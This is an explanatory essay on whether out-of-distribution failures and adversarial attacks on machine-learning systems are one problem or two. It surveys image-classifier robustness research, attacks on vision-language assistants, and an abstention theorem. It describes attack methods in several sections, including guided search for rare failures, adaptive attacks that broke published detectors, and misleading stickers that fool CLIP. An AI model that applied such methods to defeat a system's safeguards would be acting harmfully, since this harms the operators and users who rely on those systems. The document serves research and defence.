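# When adversaries push deployed AI systems out of distribution

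## The argument, and how to tell one problem from two

A machine-learning system learns its task from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. Its makers collect examples, adjust the system until it handles them well, and then test it on other examples they held back. Both sets come from the same *training distribution*, which is roughly the kinds of input that occur and how often each occurs. A good test score is evidence about inputs from that distribution and about little else. An input that is improbable under the training distribution is *out of distribution*, and even a system with an excellent score can fail badly on it. Engineers commonly respond by restricting the system to its *familiar regime*, the range of inputs that resemble those in training and testing.

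A supermarket self-checkout might have a camera that recognises loose fruit and vegetables, trained on thousands of photographs of what the shop sells. The shop then stocks dragon fruit, which none of the photographs show, and the till charges for beetroot. This is *natural novelty*, an unfamiliar input that arises without anyone intending the system to fail. Later, a shopper notices that avocados in a knotted green bag go through as onions, and he starts bagging his avocados that way every Saturday. His bag is a *chosen input*, one selected or built by someone who gains from the system's response. A chosen input need not look odd. If the camera confuses an expensive variety of apple with a cheap one, the shopper can exploit the error by simply buying the expensive variety.

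The shop can add a *gate*, a component that decides whether an image is familiar enough for the till to act on, and a *fallback*, which is what the till does when it does not proceed, in this case calling an attendant. *Abstention* means declining to decide and passing the item to a person.

If the dragon fruit and the bagged avocados are one problem, more photographs and a better gate should fix both. If they are two, the thief will still be a problem after the shop has dealt with every new fruit.

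### The argument in steps

The argument against relying on the familiar regime goes like this:

1. A system is reliable on familiar inputs.
2. Confining it to familiar inputs therefore makes it trustworthy.
3. In contested settings, someone who gains from failure picks the inputs.
4. So in contested settings confinement fails.

Each step of the argument can be disputed. First, the confining need not depend on the model. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access study of deployed systems with millions of users. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate checks, which engineers can replace quickly when a new attack appears. An attacker must then beat the checks as well as the model. But they also report that such checks were usually more ad hoc and less robust than the models behind them. For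 many systems, nobody had defined what a valid input was or how to respond safely to an invalid one.

Attacks also take money and other resources, which security engineers call the attacker's *work factor*. They try to raise it above what the attack returns, so that someone who could break a system may have no reason to. An attacker with access to a digital image before it reaches a model can swap it with little effort. Making a physical object that fools a camera takes skill and some knowledge of the model, and an object that also fools a depth sensor is harder to make and easier to notice.

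The expensive apple raises a different difficulty because it stays within the familiar regime. The gate correctly passes it, but the shop still loses money. The conclusion still holds, but this case weakens the explanation, because the attacker found an error that already existed within the distribution rather than pushing anything out of it.

### Average loss and largest loss

The disagreement has a mathematical core. Write f for the system, x for an input, y for the right answer and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, meaning the cost of the system's response when y was right. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs. Then:

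Natural risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Risk under attack = max ℓ(f(x), y), over all x in A(b)

E stands for the average, and A(b) is the set of inputs that an attacker with budget b can find and submit. The average weights each input by how often it occurs, while the maximum counts every input in A(b) in full, however rare it is.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the worst case as the largest loss over all inputs that D allows. They point out that a system with low average loss can do arbitrarily badly on a given input. Their worst case stays inside D, so it includes only inputs that could turn up in ordinary use. It also sets no budget, so it is an upper limit on what an attacker restricted to such inputs can do.

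Average loss on held-back examples is an unbiased estimate of natural risk, but a tester can only find a lower bound on the largest loss by running the best attack available. A better attack may find a larger one. When Uesato and colleagues ran stronger attacks on published defences for image classifiers, one defended model that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation fell to 0%, and another fell from 75% to below 10%.

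Suppose, for example, that a system fails on one particular input, which makes up one in 1,000,000 ordinary inputs. If the system handles 200,000 inputs a day, ordinary traffic causes one failure every five days on average. An attacker who knows the input and submits it 1,000 times a day causes 1,000 failures a day without changing the system. That is 5,000 times the natural rate, from about half a percent of the traffic.

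Testing would probably have missed the flaw. A random test of 100,000 inputs has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including the bad one, and a 95% chance of including it requires about three million inputs, or fifteen days of traffic. To help predict rare failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would draw out a harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. These forecasts don't estimate how often somebody will then repeat the worst query on purpose.

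The figure of 1,000 failures a day assumes that the attacker already has the input. If he instead tries 1,000 ordinary inputs a day, drawn at random, his first success will take 1,000 days on average. Ordinary traffic will have produced about 200 failures by then, so an attacker who searches at random is hardly worth defending against.

Guided search can find rare failures much faster than random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. From random starting positions, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers trained a second network to predict falls, using records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell more often and in related ways. They then drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it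 fell. The median search took 33 episodes, and the time needed dropped from 77 hours to six minutes. In a driving simulator, the median was 5 episodes, against 1,000 with random testing. Every starting condition came from the agent's training distribution, so these were in-distribution failures.

The same gain in efficiency, about 3,100-fold, would cut the million tries in the example to around 320, or eight hours' work. But the researchers had the agent's training records, which a thief at a till would not have.

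Feedback matters as much as the search method. A confidence score shows attackers whether they are getting closer, while a yes-or-no answer gives them less information. If a system closes an account after ten bad tries, the blind search needs 100,000 accounts and the guided one needs 32. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so they recommend cutting such users off early. They also observed that inputs that were merely out of distribution, if not stopped, caused undefined behaviour in later components, which leaked information about the system. A gate built for natural novelty can therefore slow an attacker's search even if it would not catch the final attack.

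The operator gets feedback too, and a thousand identical submissions a day are easy to spot. The attack pays only if the attacker gains more before the operator blocks it than he loses by searching, submitting and perhaps being caught. If he earns $2 per failure and the operator takes three days to block him, a thousand submissions a day earn him $6,000. A search that costs $10,000 would then not be worthwhile unless the same flaw exists in other companies' systems or he can sell what he knows.

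### What attackers do

The set A(b) depends on what an attacker is free to submit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted the possibilities by how tightly circumstances bind him. In the tightest case he receives an ordinary input and may change it only so slightly that no person could tell. Most research on defences up to then had studied a mathematical stand-in for this case, and the researchers could not find one real product where an attacker needed it. The other four cases all have plausible examples:

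- A pirate who streams a boxing match must keep the match watchable, but he may crop it or film it off a television.
- Someone on a face-recognition watchlist may wear any disguise that a guard would take for a normal face.
- A spammer may write anything that still delivers the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone may hold anything whatever up to its camera.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the term *adversarial example* to every input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Much of the literature uses it only for an ordinary input altered so that a model gets it wrong. The narrower sense is useful because real attackers often alter nothing. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified, ordinary inputs and waits for an error. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each still made some errors on ordinary test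 data. They also found cases where people fooled a phone app that detects hot dogs, sometimes with plain photographs of a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Attackers also choose the easiest method. Researchers often study an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

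The five co-authors disagreed in print about whether more errors make a classifier less secure. According to the main text, a classifier with more errors can only be easier to attack, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making the system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, objected that the number of errors is usually irrelevant to security. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, whether it works every time, and whether it carries over to other models. The arithmetic above supports Goodfellow, because one repeatable error in a million inputs did more harm than scattered unrepeatable ones would. But the main text is right about the test set attack, which needs only ordinary errors.

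Who moves first matters more than either consideration. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds anything, his inputs form an ordinary distribution that the defender can sample and train on. The green bags become one more kind of produce missing from the photographs. If the attacker moves second, as an *adaptive attacker* who knows or can probe the defence, he changes his method in response, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Several research groups published detectors for adversarial examples that worked when the attacker moved first. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them by adapting their attacks to the detectors.

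Computer security had drawn a similar distinction long before. In 1995 Anderson and Needham wrote *Programming Satan's Computer*, about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet experts kept finding flaws in published ones years later, and a flaw in one that Needham had co-designed took seventeen years to come to light. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the opponent. Ordinary engineering deals with a computer that goes wrong at random (Murphy's computer), whereas a network controlled by an enemy gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier added that the adversary does this again and again.

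One of their cases has the same structure as the frequency example. A large British bank let its cash machines work offline at night, and a criminal discovered he could draw on other people's accounts with his own PIN, because nothing tied the PIN on a card to the account number. A random fault would almost never produce a card that paired one customer's PIN with another's account number. He taught the trick to others, who didn't have to find the flaw themselves, and the bank had to move to fully online processing.

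Surveys of banks and electricity meters showed that most real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management, and Anderson and Needham did not claim that attackers are usually brilliant. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson concluded from the banking survey that designers had been working with the wrong picture of the threat. He and Needham also suggested that techniques for dealing with Satan's computer might help with Murphy's.

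### The four tests

Whether that hope holds for machine learning is an empirical question, and it has at least four parts, which can have different answers.

| Test | Counts for one problem | Counts for two |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The same flaw produces failures from natural novelty and from chosen inputs | Chosen inputs work through something that novelty leaves alone, such as a rule operating as designed |
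| Measurement | Results on natural inputs predict results under attack | Systems with equal results on natural inputs differ widely under attack |
| Remedy | A fix for one kind of failure also reduces the other | The fix leaves the other kind as it was, or makes it worse |
| Safe fallback | The same response is safe whatever lies behind the input | Someone can gain by triggering the response |

Evidence about the cause points to one problem, since researchers have measured a link between image classifiers' errors under random noise and their adversarial examples. Evidence about the remedy points to two, since many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased errors on ordinary test images. They reproduce a calculation that one of these defences beats an undefended model only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. The fallback test is the easiest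 to overlook, since a gate that abstains may block every wrong answer and still help a rival who profits from the abstentions.

A fallen stop sign shows how the answers can differ. Whether wind or a vandal knocked it over, the car has no upright sign to detect, so the cause of the failure is the same. A test track with fallen signs measures how the car copes in both cases, though weather records can't be used to predict vandalism. A map of where signs should stand also helps in both cases. But if the car's fallback is to stop in the road when it is unsure, the passengers lose a few minutes after a storm, while a vandal who wanted the road blocked gets what he wanted.

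## Image classifiers: natural shift and crafted errors measured side by side

Image classification is the field where researchers have measured both failures on the same models. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "red fox". Most experiments use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers then test the trained classifier on pictures altered with noise, blur or simulated fog, on new photographs from other sources, and on adversarial examples, whose pixel changes are usually too small for a person to notice.

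### Noise and the nearest error

The best evidence for a single cause comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start from the *error set*, which contains every input that a classifier gets wrong. The error rate in random noise measures how much of the space around a picture this set fills. An attacker needs only the point in the set closest to the picture. If the boundary of the error set is flat, the error rate in noise determines the distance to that point.

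A picture is a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and so a point in a space of n dimensions. Suppose that the classifier gets the picture right and that its errors begin at a flat wall a distance d away. Now add random noise to every number independently, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Only movement towards the wall matters. In any single direction the noise moves the picture by an amount that again follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however large n is. The classifier fails when this movement exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, the error rate m is:

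m = Φ(−d/s), and therefore d = −s Φ⁻¹(m)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which puts the nearest error about 2.3s from the picture.

A typical noisy picture lies much further off. Each of the n numbers moves by roughly s, so by Pythagoras the whole picture moves by about s√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is 388. The typical noisy picture is 388s away, and the nearest error is about 167 times closer. The gap comes entirely from the number of dimensions, as the figures for s = 0.1 and a 1% error rate show:

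| Numbers in the input | Distance to a typical noisy input | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 colour) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

Noise spreads its movement over 150,528 directions, and almost none of that movement brings the picture closer to the classifier's boundary. An attacker puts all the movement into the one direction that does. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 is easy to see, but a distance of 0.23, spread evenly over all the numbers in the large picture, changes each by less than a sixth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A classifier that fails on one noisy picture in a hundred should therefore be expected to have invisible adversarial examples, even if there is nothing strange about its boundary.

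The formula also shows that reducing errors in noise does little to hinder an attacker. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the decision boundary, from 2.33s to 4.75s.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on trained networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to look for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures fell close to the predicted line. The model that deviated most was adversarially trained, and its errors were further away than the formula predicted.

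The measured distances are only upper limits on how far away the nearest error is. For one ImageNet picture, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" implied that the nearest error with that label was at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The relation between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error also failed outright for one classifier of handwritten digits, which adversarial training had made better at withstanding small changes but no better at handling noise.

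A second result doesn't assume a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve distributions, implies that if any classifier fails on a share m of noisy pictures (with m below one half), at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −s Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. The theorem doesn't prove that the clean photograph at the center of the noisy pictures has an error nearby. The five models that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the theoretical limit, so pushing errors much further from noisy pictures would require fewer errors in noise.

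Errors from random noise and from small crafted changes therefore appear to share a cause. This link also gives researchers a simple way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including image compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken. On noisy images, none did better than an ordinary model. Measuring errors in noise is much easier than running a strong attack, and it would have exposed the weakness of these defences before publication.

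Training against one kind of error only partly protected against the other. Training on noisy pictures gave some protection against attacks, and adversarial training reduced errors on average across a benchmark of 15 corruptions. But adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on pictures with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and both kinds of training lowered accuracy in heavy fog. An ImageNet model trained on noisy pictures scored 57% on very noisy pictures but 10% on the same pictures after JPEG compression, which was not designed to cause errors and made a difference that people can hardly see.

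### New photographs

Researchers add noise and simulated fog to existing photographs, but much natural novelty consists of new scenes, objects and cameras, like the dragon fruit at the till. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether progress on altered pictures carries over to unaltered ones. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They call a shift *synthetic* if researchers modified the pictures and *natural* if every picture is an untouched photograph or video frame.

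Comparing models by their accuracy on new photographs is misleading, because a model that does better on ordinary tests usually does better on new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore defined *effective robustness* as the accuracy a model has beyond what its ordinary score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β comes from a line fitted to ordinary models and gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that get 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one. A model that scores 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of 7 points. A second model that scores 90% and 76% does slightly better than the first on the shifted test, but if ordinary models at 90% get 79%, its effective robustness is −3 points.

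A fix can raise this figure just by lowering the model's accuracy on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on shifted data that the fix produces in the same model. A useful fix has to improve both figures.

The study's main natural test was ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's own test set. People do about equally well on the two sets, but every model is less accurate on ImageNetV2. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most models with a fix for noise, blur or attacks followed the same pattern. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, and −0.05 with the accuracy that models lost under attack.

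Those correlations would be low partly because effective robustness varied so little between models. Among the more accurate models, the best had an effective robustness of about two points on ImageNetV2. But the small spread also shows that years of work on synthetic robustness had produced almost no gain on a careful replica of the original test.

Larger and more varied training data helped modestly. A model trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, the best result Taori and colleagues reported for training on much larger collections. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness, so quantity alone did not explain the gain.

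Adversarial training usually did not carry over to natural shifts, but there were two exceptions. The first was a video test that scored each model on its worst frame among about twenty that a person would find nearly identical. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two such sets. The test resembles an attack because both measure the worst result over small changes, although here a camera produced the changes. However, the models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that their relative robustness was negative on both sets. The second exception was a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of actual accuracy.

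### When protection against attacks makes a natural failure worse

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) give a reason to expect that adversarial training can do harm in some natural conditions. They distinguish *core features*, which determine the right answer, from *spurious features*, which tend to accompany it in the training data. In a photograph of a gull, the bird is a core feature and the sea behind it is a spurious one.

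The mathematical case uses a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. An attacker who can move the features by a total distance ε can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adversarial training therefore leads to shorter weight vectors. Suppose that one core feature and one spurious feature nearly always agree. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives a length of 1. Weights of 0.5 on each feature give nearly the same predictions and a length of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The same attacker can then shift the prediction 29% less, because he has to divide his effort between two features. But the model does worse when gulls appear over land, because half of its prediction now depends on the sea, the spurious feature.

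Whether the spurious feature gives protection depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, the effect of the attack depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the spurious feature gives no protection. It does give protection if it varies on a larger scale than the core feature, because a smaller weight on it then contributes as much to the model's output.

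To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Ten had trained against attacks limited by total distance and ten against attacks limited by the change to each pixel. In one experiment, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same category and then onto random ones. Nine of the ten distance-trained models and five of the ten pixel-trained models lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than ordinary models did. The relative loss was 18.9% in the most heavily trained of the larger networks, compared with 9.7% in its ordinary counterpart.

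The harm also appeared on ObjectNet, a set of photos that workers took of household objects at home, from unusual angles. Adversarially trained models did worse there than their lower standard accuracy would explain. They showed no such extra drop on noise, blur and similar corruptions, and Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Blur affects both the bird and the sea but preserves the association between them, which a new setting breaks.

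This trade-off can also arise between two kinds of attack, because someone who wants to fool a classifier can choose where to photograph an object. Training against small pixel changes could then help an attacker who controls the background, even as it stops one who edits the file.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They train one classifier, use it to compute attacks on the training data, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. They then test both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer. The result depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the answer in training and how easily a classifier can separate the categories by each feature.

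When the spurious association was moderate, training on data with small adversarial changes to every feature improved accuracy on the balanced test over a wide range of settings. When the association was severe, this training improved accuracy only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and it reduced accuracy if the spurious feature was easier. Training on attacks limited by total distance brought no consistent benefit.

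The result fits the earlier theoretical finding that attacks on every feature at once cause trouble only under certain conditions. It gives engineers little practical guidance yet, because Wang and colleagues used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real pictures. Engineers still have to test a particular camera system on pictures that break the usual associations to find out whether adversarial training will help or hurt it.

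### What a common cause would settle

By 2019 some robustness researchers had concluded from this kind of evidence that training picks up whatever correlations predict the label, including superficial ones. An ImageNet classifier, for example, can reach 50% accuracy from fine detail alone, in pictures that look blank grey to a person. They argued that the model fails when those correlations change, and that an adversarial example is the worst change somebody has found. On this view, adversarial training replaces fine-detail cues with coarser but still superficial ones, which is why fog and low contrast then cause more errors. The researchers wanted the field to spend less effort on tiny pixel changes and to build harder and more varied test sets.

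Security researchers can accept this explanation of the cause and still reject the advice about testing, because testers choose even a varied test set before an adaptive attacker acts.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on the set. But Taori and colleagues found that above the ResNet-50's level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard because they had been selected against one model, and later models soon did much better on them. An attacker who repeated the selection against each new model would have kept the set hard.

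Suppose a tester wants to show, from noise alone, that no error lies within 5s of a picture. By the noise formula, even with a perfectly flat boundary, the error rate in noise would have to be below about one in 3.5 million. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the tester would need to run roughly ten million noisy copies of that one picture without a failure. Ford and colleagues are right that a model with errors in noise is already insecure against small changes. But the converse is of little use to a defender, because no practical number of random tests can establish that the errors are gone.

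The advice to look beyond tiny changes is still sound. Gilmer and colleagues had found no real product whose attackers needed changes that small, and a defence tuned to them can leave a model open to cruder methods. Taori and colleagues wanted every robust model tested on natural shifts, but they warned against using their results as a reason to stop work on adversarial examples. They called these "a genuine security problem" whether or not the two kinds of robustness are related. Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the detectors for adversarial examples, co-wrote both their study and the one on noise.

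### Vision-language models since 2025

The network measurements so far all come from classifiers from 2022 or earlier. Many newer systems use *vision-language models*, which learn from pictures paired with text. The best known is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which learns to match pictures with captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Many chat assistants that accept pictures use CLIP's *encoder*, the component that turns a picture into numbers.

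Larger training sets and models have continued to improve robustness, but slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. The rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. On their fitted line, going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. That probably overstates the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

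Despite the name, none of these attacks adapts to the model. The alterations were random changes, geometric patterns, pasted objects, standard corruptions and artistic renditions, and every model faced the same types. The study is therefore best read as measuring synthetic and natural shift. In one small test of transfer, the researchers trained networks on pictures covered with coloured patterns. This training protected the networks against patterns with new shapes but not against patterns with new colours, and an attacker could change the colours quickly.

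Web-scale data has helped much less against attackers with full access to the model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open assistant that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model. Without a defence, its performance at captioning pictures and answering questions about them fell to near zero under strong attacks. CLIP performs well on many natural shifts, so on the measurement test this result counts as evidence that natural shift and crafted errors are two separate problems.

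The effect of adversarial training also depended on where it was applied. When Malik and colleagues applied it to the whole assistant with an ordinary encoder, performance dropped on both clean and attacked pictures. It worked when they started from an encoder already trained on attacked picture-and-caption pairs at web scale. With such encoders, accuracy on questions about attacked pictures averaged 11.7 points higher than with earlier defences, which had adjusted CLIP's encoder while keeping its output close to the original.

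*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) later tested those earlier encoders without pixel-level attacks. It compared 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked pictures. The fine-tuned versions averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck to them. Plain CLIP did better on both. Google's SigLIP2, a newer family, did best overall, although it wasn't designed to resist attacks.

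An attacker chooses the misleading labels and needs only a pen and a sticker to make them, whereas invisible pixel changes take more skill. Defending the encoder against pixel changes therefore made it more vulnerable to a less skilled attacker. Jia and colleagues did not compute effective robustness, so part of this added vulnerability may reflect a general drop in accuracy, although they describe the models' ordinary ImageNet scores as comparable.

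A plausible mechanism is that adversarial fine-tuning removes some of the detail CLIP's encoder needs to distinguish difficult photographs. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning makes the encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel changes, and also less expressive. The paper advises against relying on this fine-tuning alone.

Some methods that help with synthetic shift have also helped with natural shift on a small scale. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adapts CLIP to incoming images as it runs. The method helped with synthetic corruptions and also beat its strongest competitor by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four sets of unaltered or hand-drawn images. None of the four sets involves an opponent who responds to the method. Researchers still tend to study non-adversarial shift and adversarial robustness separately. For example,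 *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) places its tests in the tradition of common corruptions and treats adversarial robustness as a distinct line of work.

The effectiveness of the least demanding defence in the recent work depends on what the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of each incoming picture raised an undefended assistant's performance under attack from near zero to about that of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. Their attacker knew the model completely but did not know that the operator was transforming the pictures. Random resizing, one of the older defences, had also looked good until attackers took it into account. The result therefore supports using such transformations against attackers who cannot discover them, but is little evidence that they would stop attackers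 who can.

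## Refusing unfamiliar inputs: a guarantee against any test data

The defences for image classifiers try to make the model answer correctly on any picture, but a system can also decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a learner that may abstain can limit its errors on any test inputs, including naturally unfamiliar ones and ones chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing power. The proof does not assume that test inputs resemble the training data, but it assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes and that some rule among those the learner searches gets every input right.

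### What the theorem guarantees

The learner receives n labelled training examples from a distribution P, representing honest traffic, and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs it will answer. Goldwasser and colleagues want the learner to make few mistakes on the test batch and refuse few inputs from P. Either goal is trivial alone; for example, a learner that refuses everything makes no mistakes.

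How well the learner can do depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of rules it chooses from, which measures how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points positive or negative, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, suppose each rule labels the numbers inside a particular interval positive and all others negative. This class has d = 2 because it can shatter two points but not three, since no interval contains the outer two points without the middle one.

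In the version with an attacker, the test batch starts as n fresh inputs from P. The attacker sees h, the training data and the algorithm, and replaces as many test inputs as he likes with anything he likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever he does, the learner answers wrongly on at most a share ε of the test batch and refuses at most a share ε of the original honest inputs, where

ε = √( (2d/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

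For intervals and δ = 1%, this gives ε = 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 0.9% with a million. In ordinary learning, where test inputs also come from P, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks with √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times the data instead of twice. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate for some classes.

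If the test inputs come naturally from some other distribution instead of being chosen by an adversary, the same algorithm gives a guarantee of the same form, with larger constants, for future inputs from that distribution. One remedy therefore covers both cases, which by the remedy test is evidence that they are one problem, at least where the assumptions hold.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm, Rejectron, repeats a simple search:

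1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Look for another classifier c, from the same class, that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2 with what remains.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on everything outside the refused regions.

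The search in step 2 keeps errors low. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search could have picked the true rule as c and would not have stopped.

Refusals of honest inputs also stay low. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and no round removes a training example. The refused region is therefore fairly simple and contains none of the n training examples. Honest inputs follow the same distribution as those examples, so the region is unlikely to contain many honest inputs. This bound covers every region the search could return, so it holds however the attacker steers the search.

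Suppose a learner of intervals has six training points. Those at 2, 3, 4 and 5 are positive, and those at 1 and 6 are negative. The true interval must end between 5 and 6, but the data do not show where. An ordinary learner might place each boundary at the midpoint and choose the interval from 1.5 to 5.5. If the true interval ends at 5.1, an attacker who knows this can put all six test points between 5.1 and 5.5. The learner labels them all positive and gets every one wrong, despite a perfect score in training. A learner that stops at 5 is no safer, because the true interval might end at 5.9.

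Rejectron starts with the same classifier, then finds that the interval from 1.5 to 5 fits the training data equally well but gives the opposite answer on all six test points. It refuses everything above 5 and up to 5.5. This excludes all six points, so it stops without having made an error. If the attacker had spread his points over the whole gap, a second round, using an interval that ends just short of 6, would have removed those above 5.5.

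Honest users lose only the answers in the gap. With six training points that could be a large loss, and the theorem's bound is above 100%, so the example only illustrates the mechanism. With 1,000 training points, the two on either side of the true endpoint are much closer together. On average about two honest inputs in a thousand fall between them, or four in a thousand counting both ends of the interval. The theorem's bound at that sample size is much looser, at 21.6%, because it must also cover harder cases, such as a training sample with no positive points, where the learner has to refuse any stretch that contains many test points and no training points.

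Whether Rejectron refuses a point at 5.3 depends on how many other test points fall in the gap. If one test point in 10,000 falls there, the disagreement is below ε and the learner answers. If a thousand do, it refuses them all. Goldwasser and colleagues give the natural example of lung scans during the COVID outbreak, where each new scan might pass as normal but a cluster of them is suspicious.

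An experiment tested the idea on handwritten letters. The training set held eight lower-case letters, and ordinary examples of these made up half of each test set. The other half was capitals in the natural test and, in the adversarial test, 3,000 barely altered copies of one misread example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a leading network designed to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% in the natural test and 76.78% in the adversarial one. By the measurement test, this gap is evidence that natural and adversarial shifts are two different problems. A simplified, one-round version of Rejectron trains a model to tell test inputs from training inputs, then refuses those that are clearly from the test set. It made few errors and refused few ordinary letters in both tests, but it has no guarantee, and the attacker in the experiment did not adapt to it.

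### What the guarantee leaves open

A share ε of errors can be enough for an attacker. In the earlier frequency example, the attacker's repeated input made up about half a percent of the traffic, so a learner with ε at 1% may let every copy through. By the formula, holding both errors and refusals below 0.5% would take about 3.7 million labelled examples and as many test inputs, even for intervals. The operator can instead tolerate fewer errors and accept more refusals.

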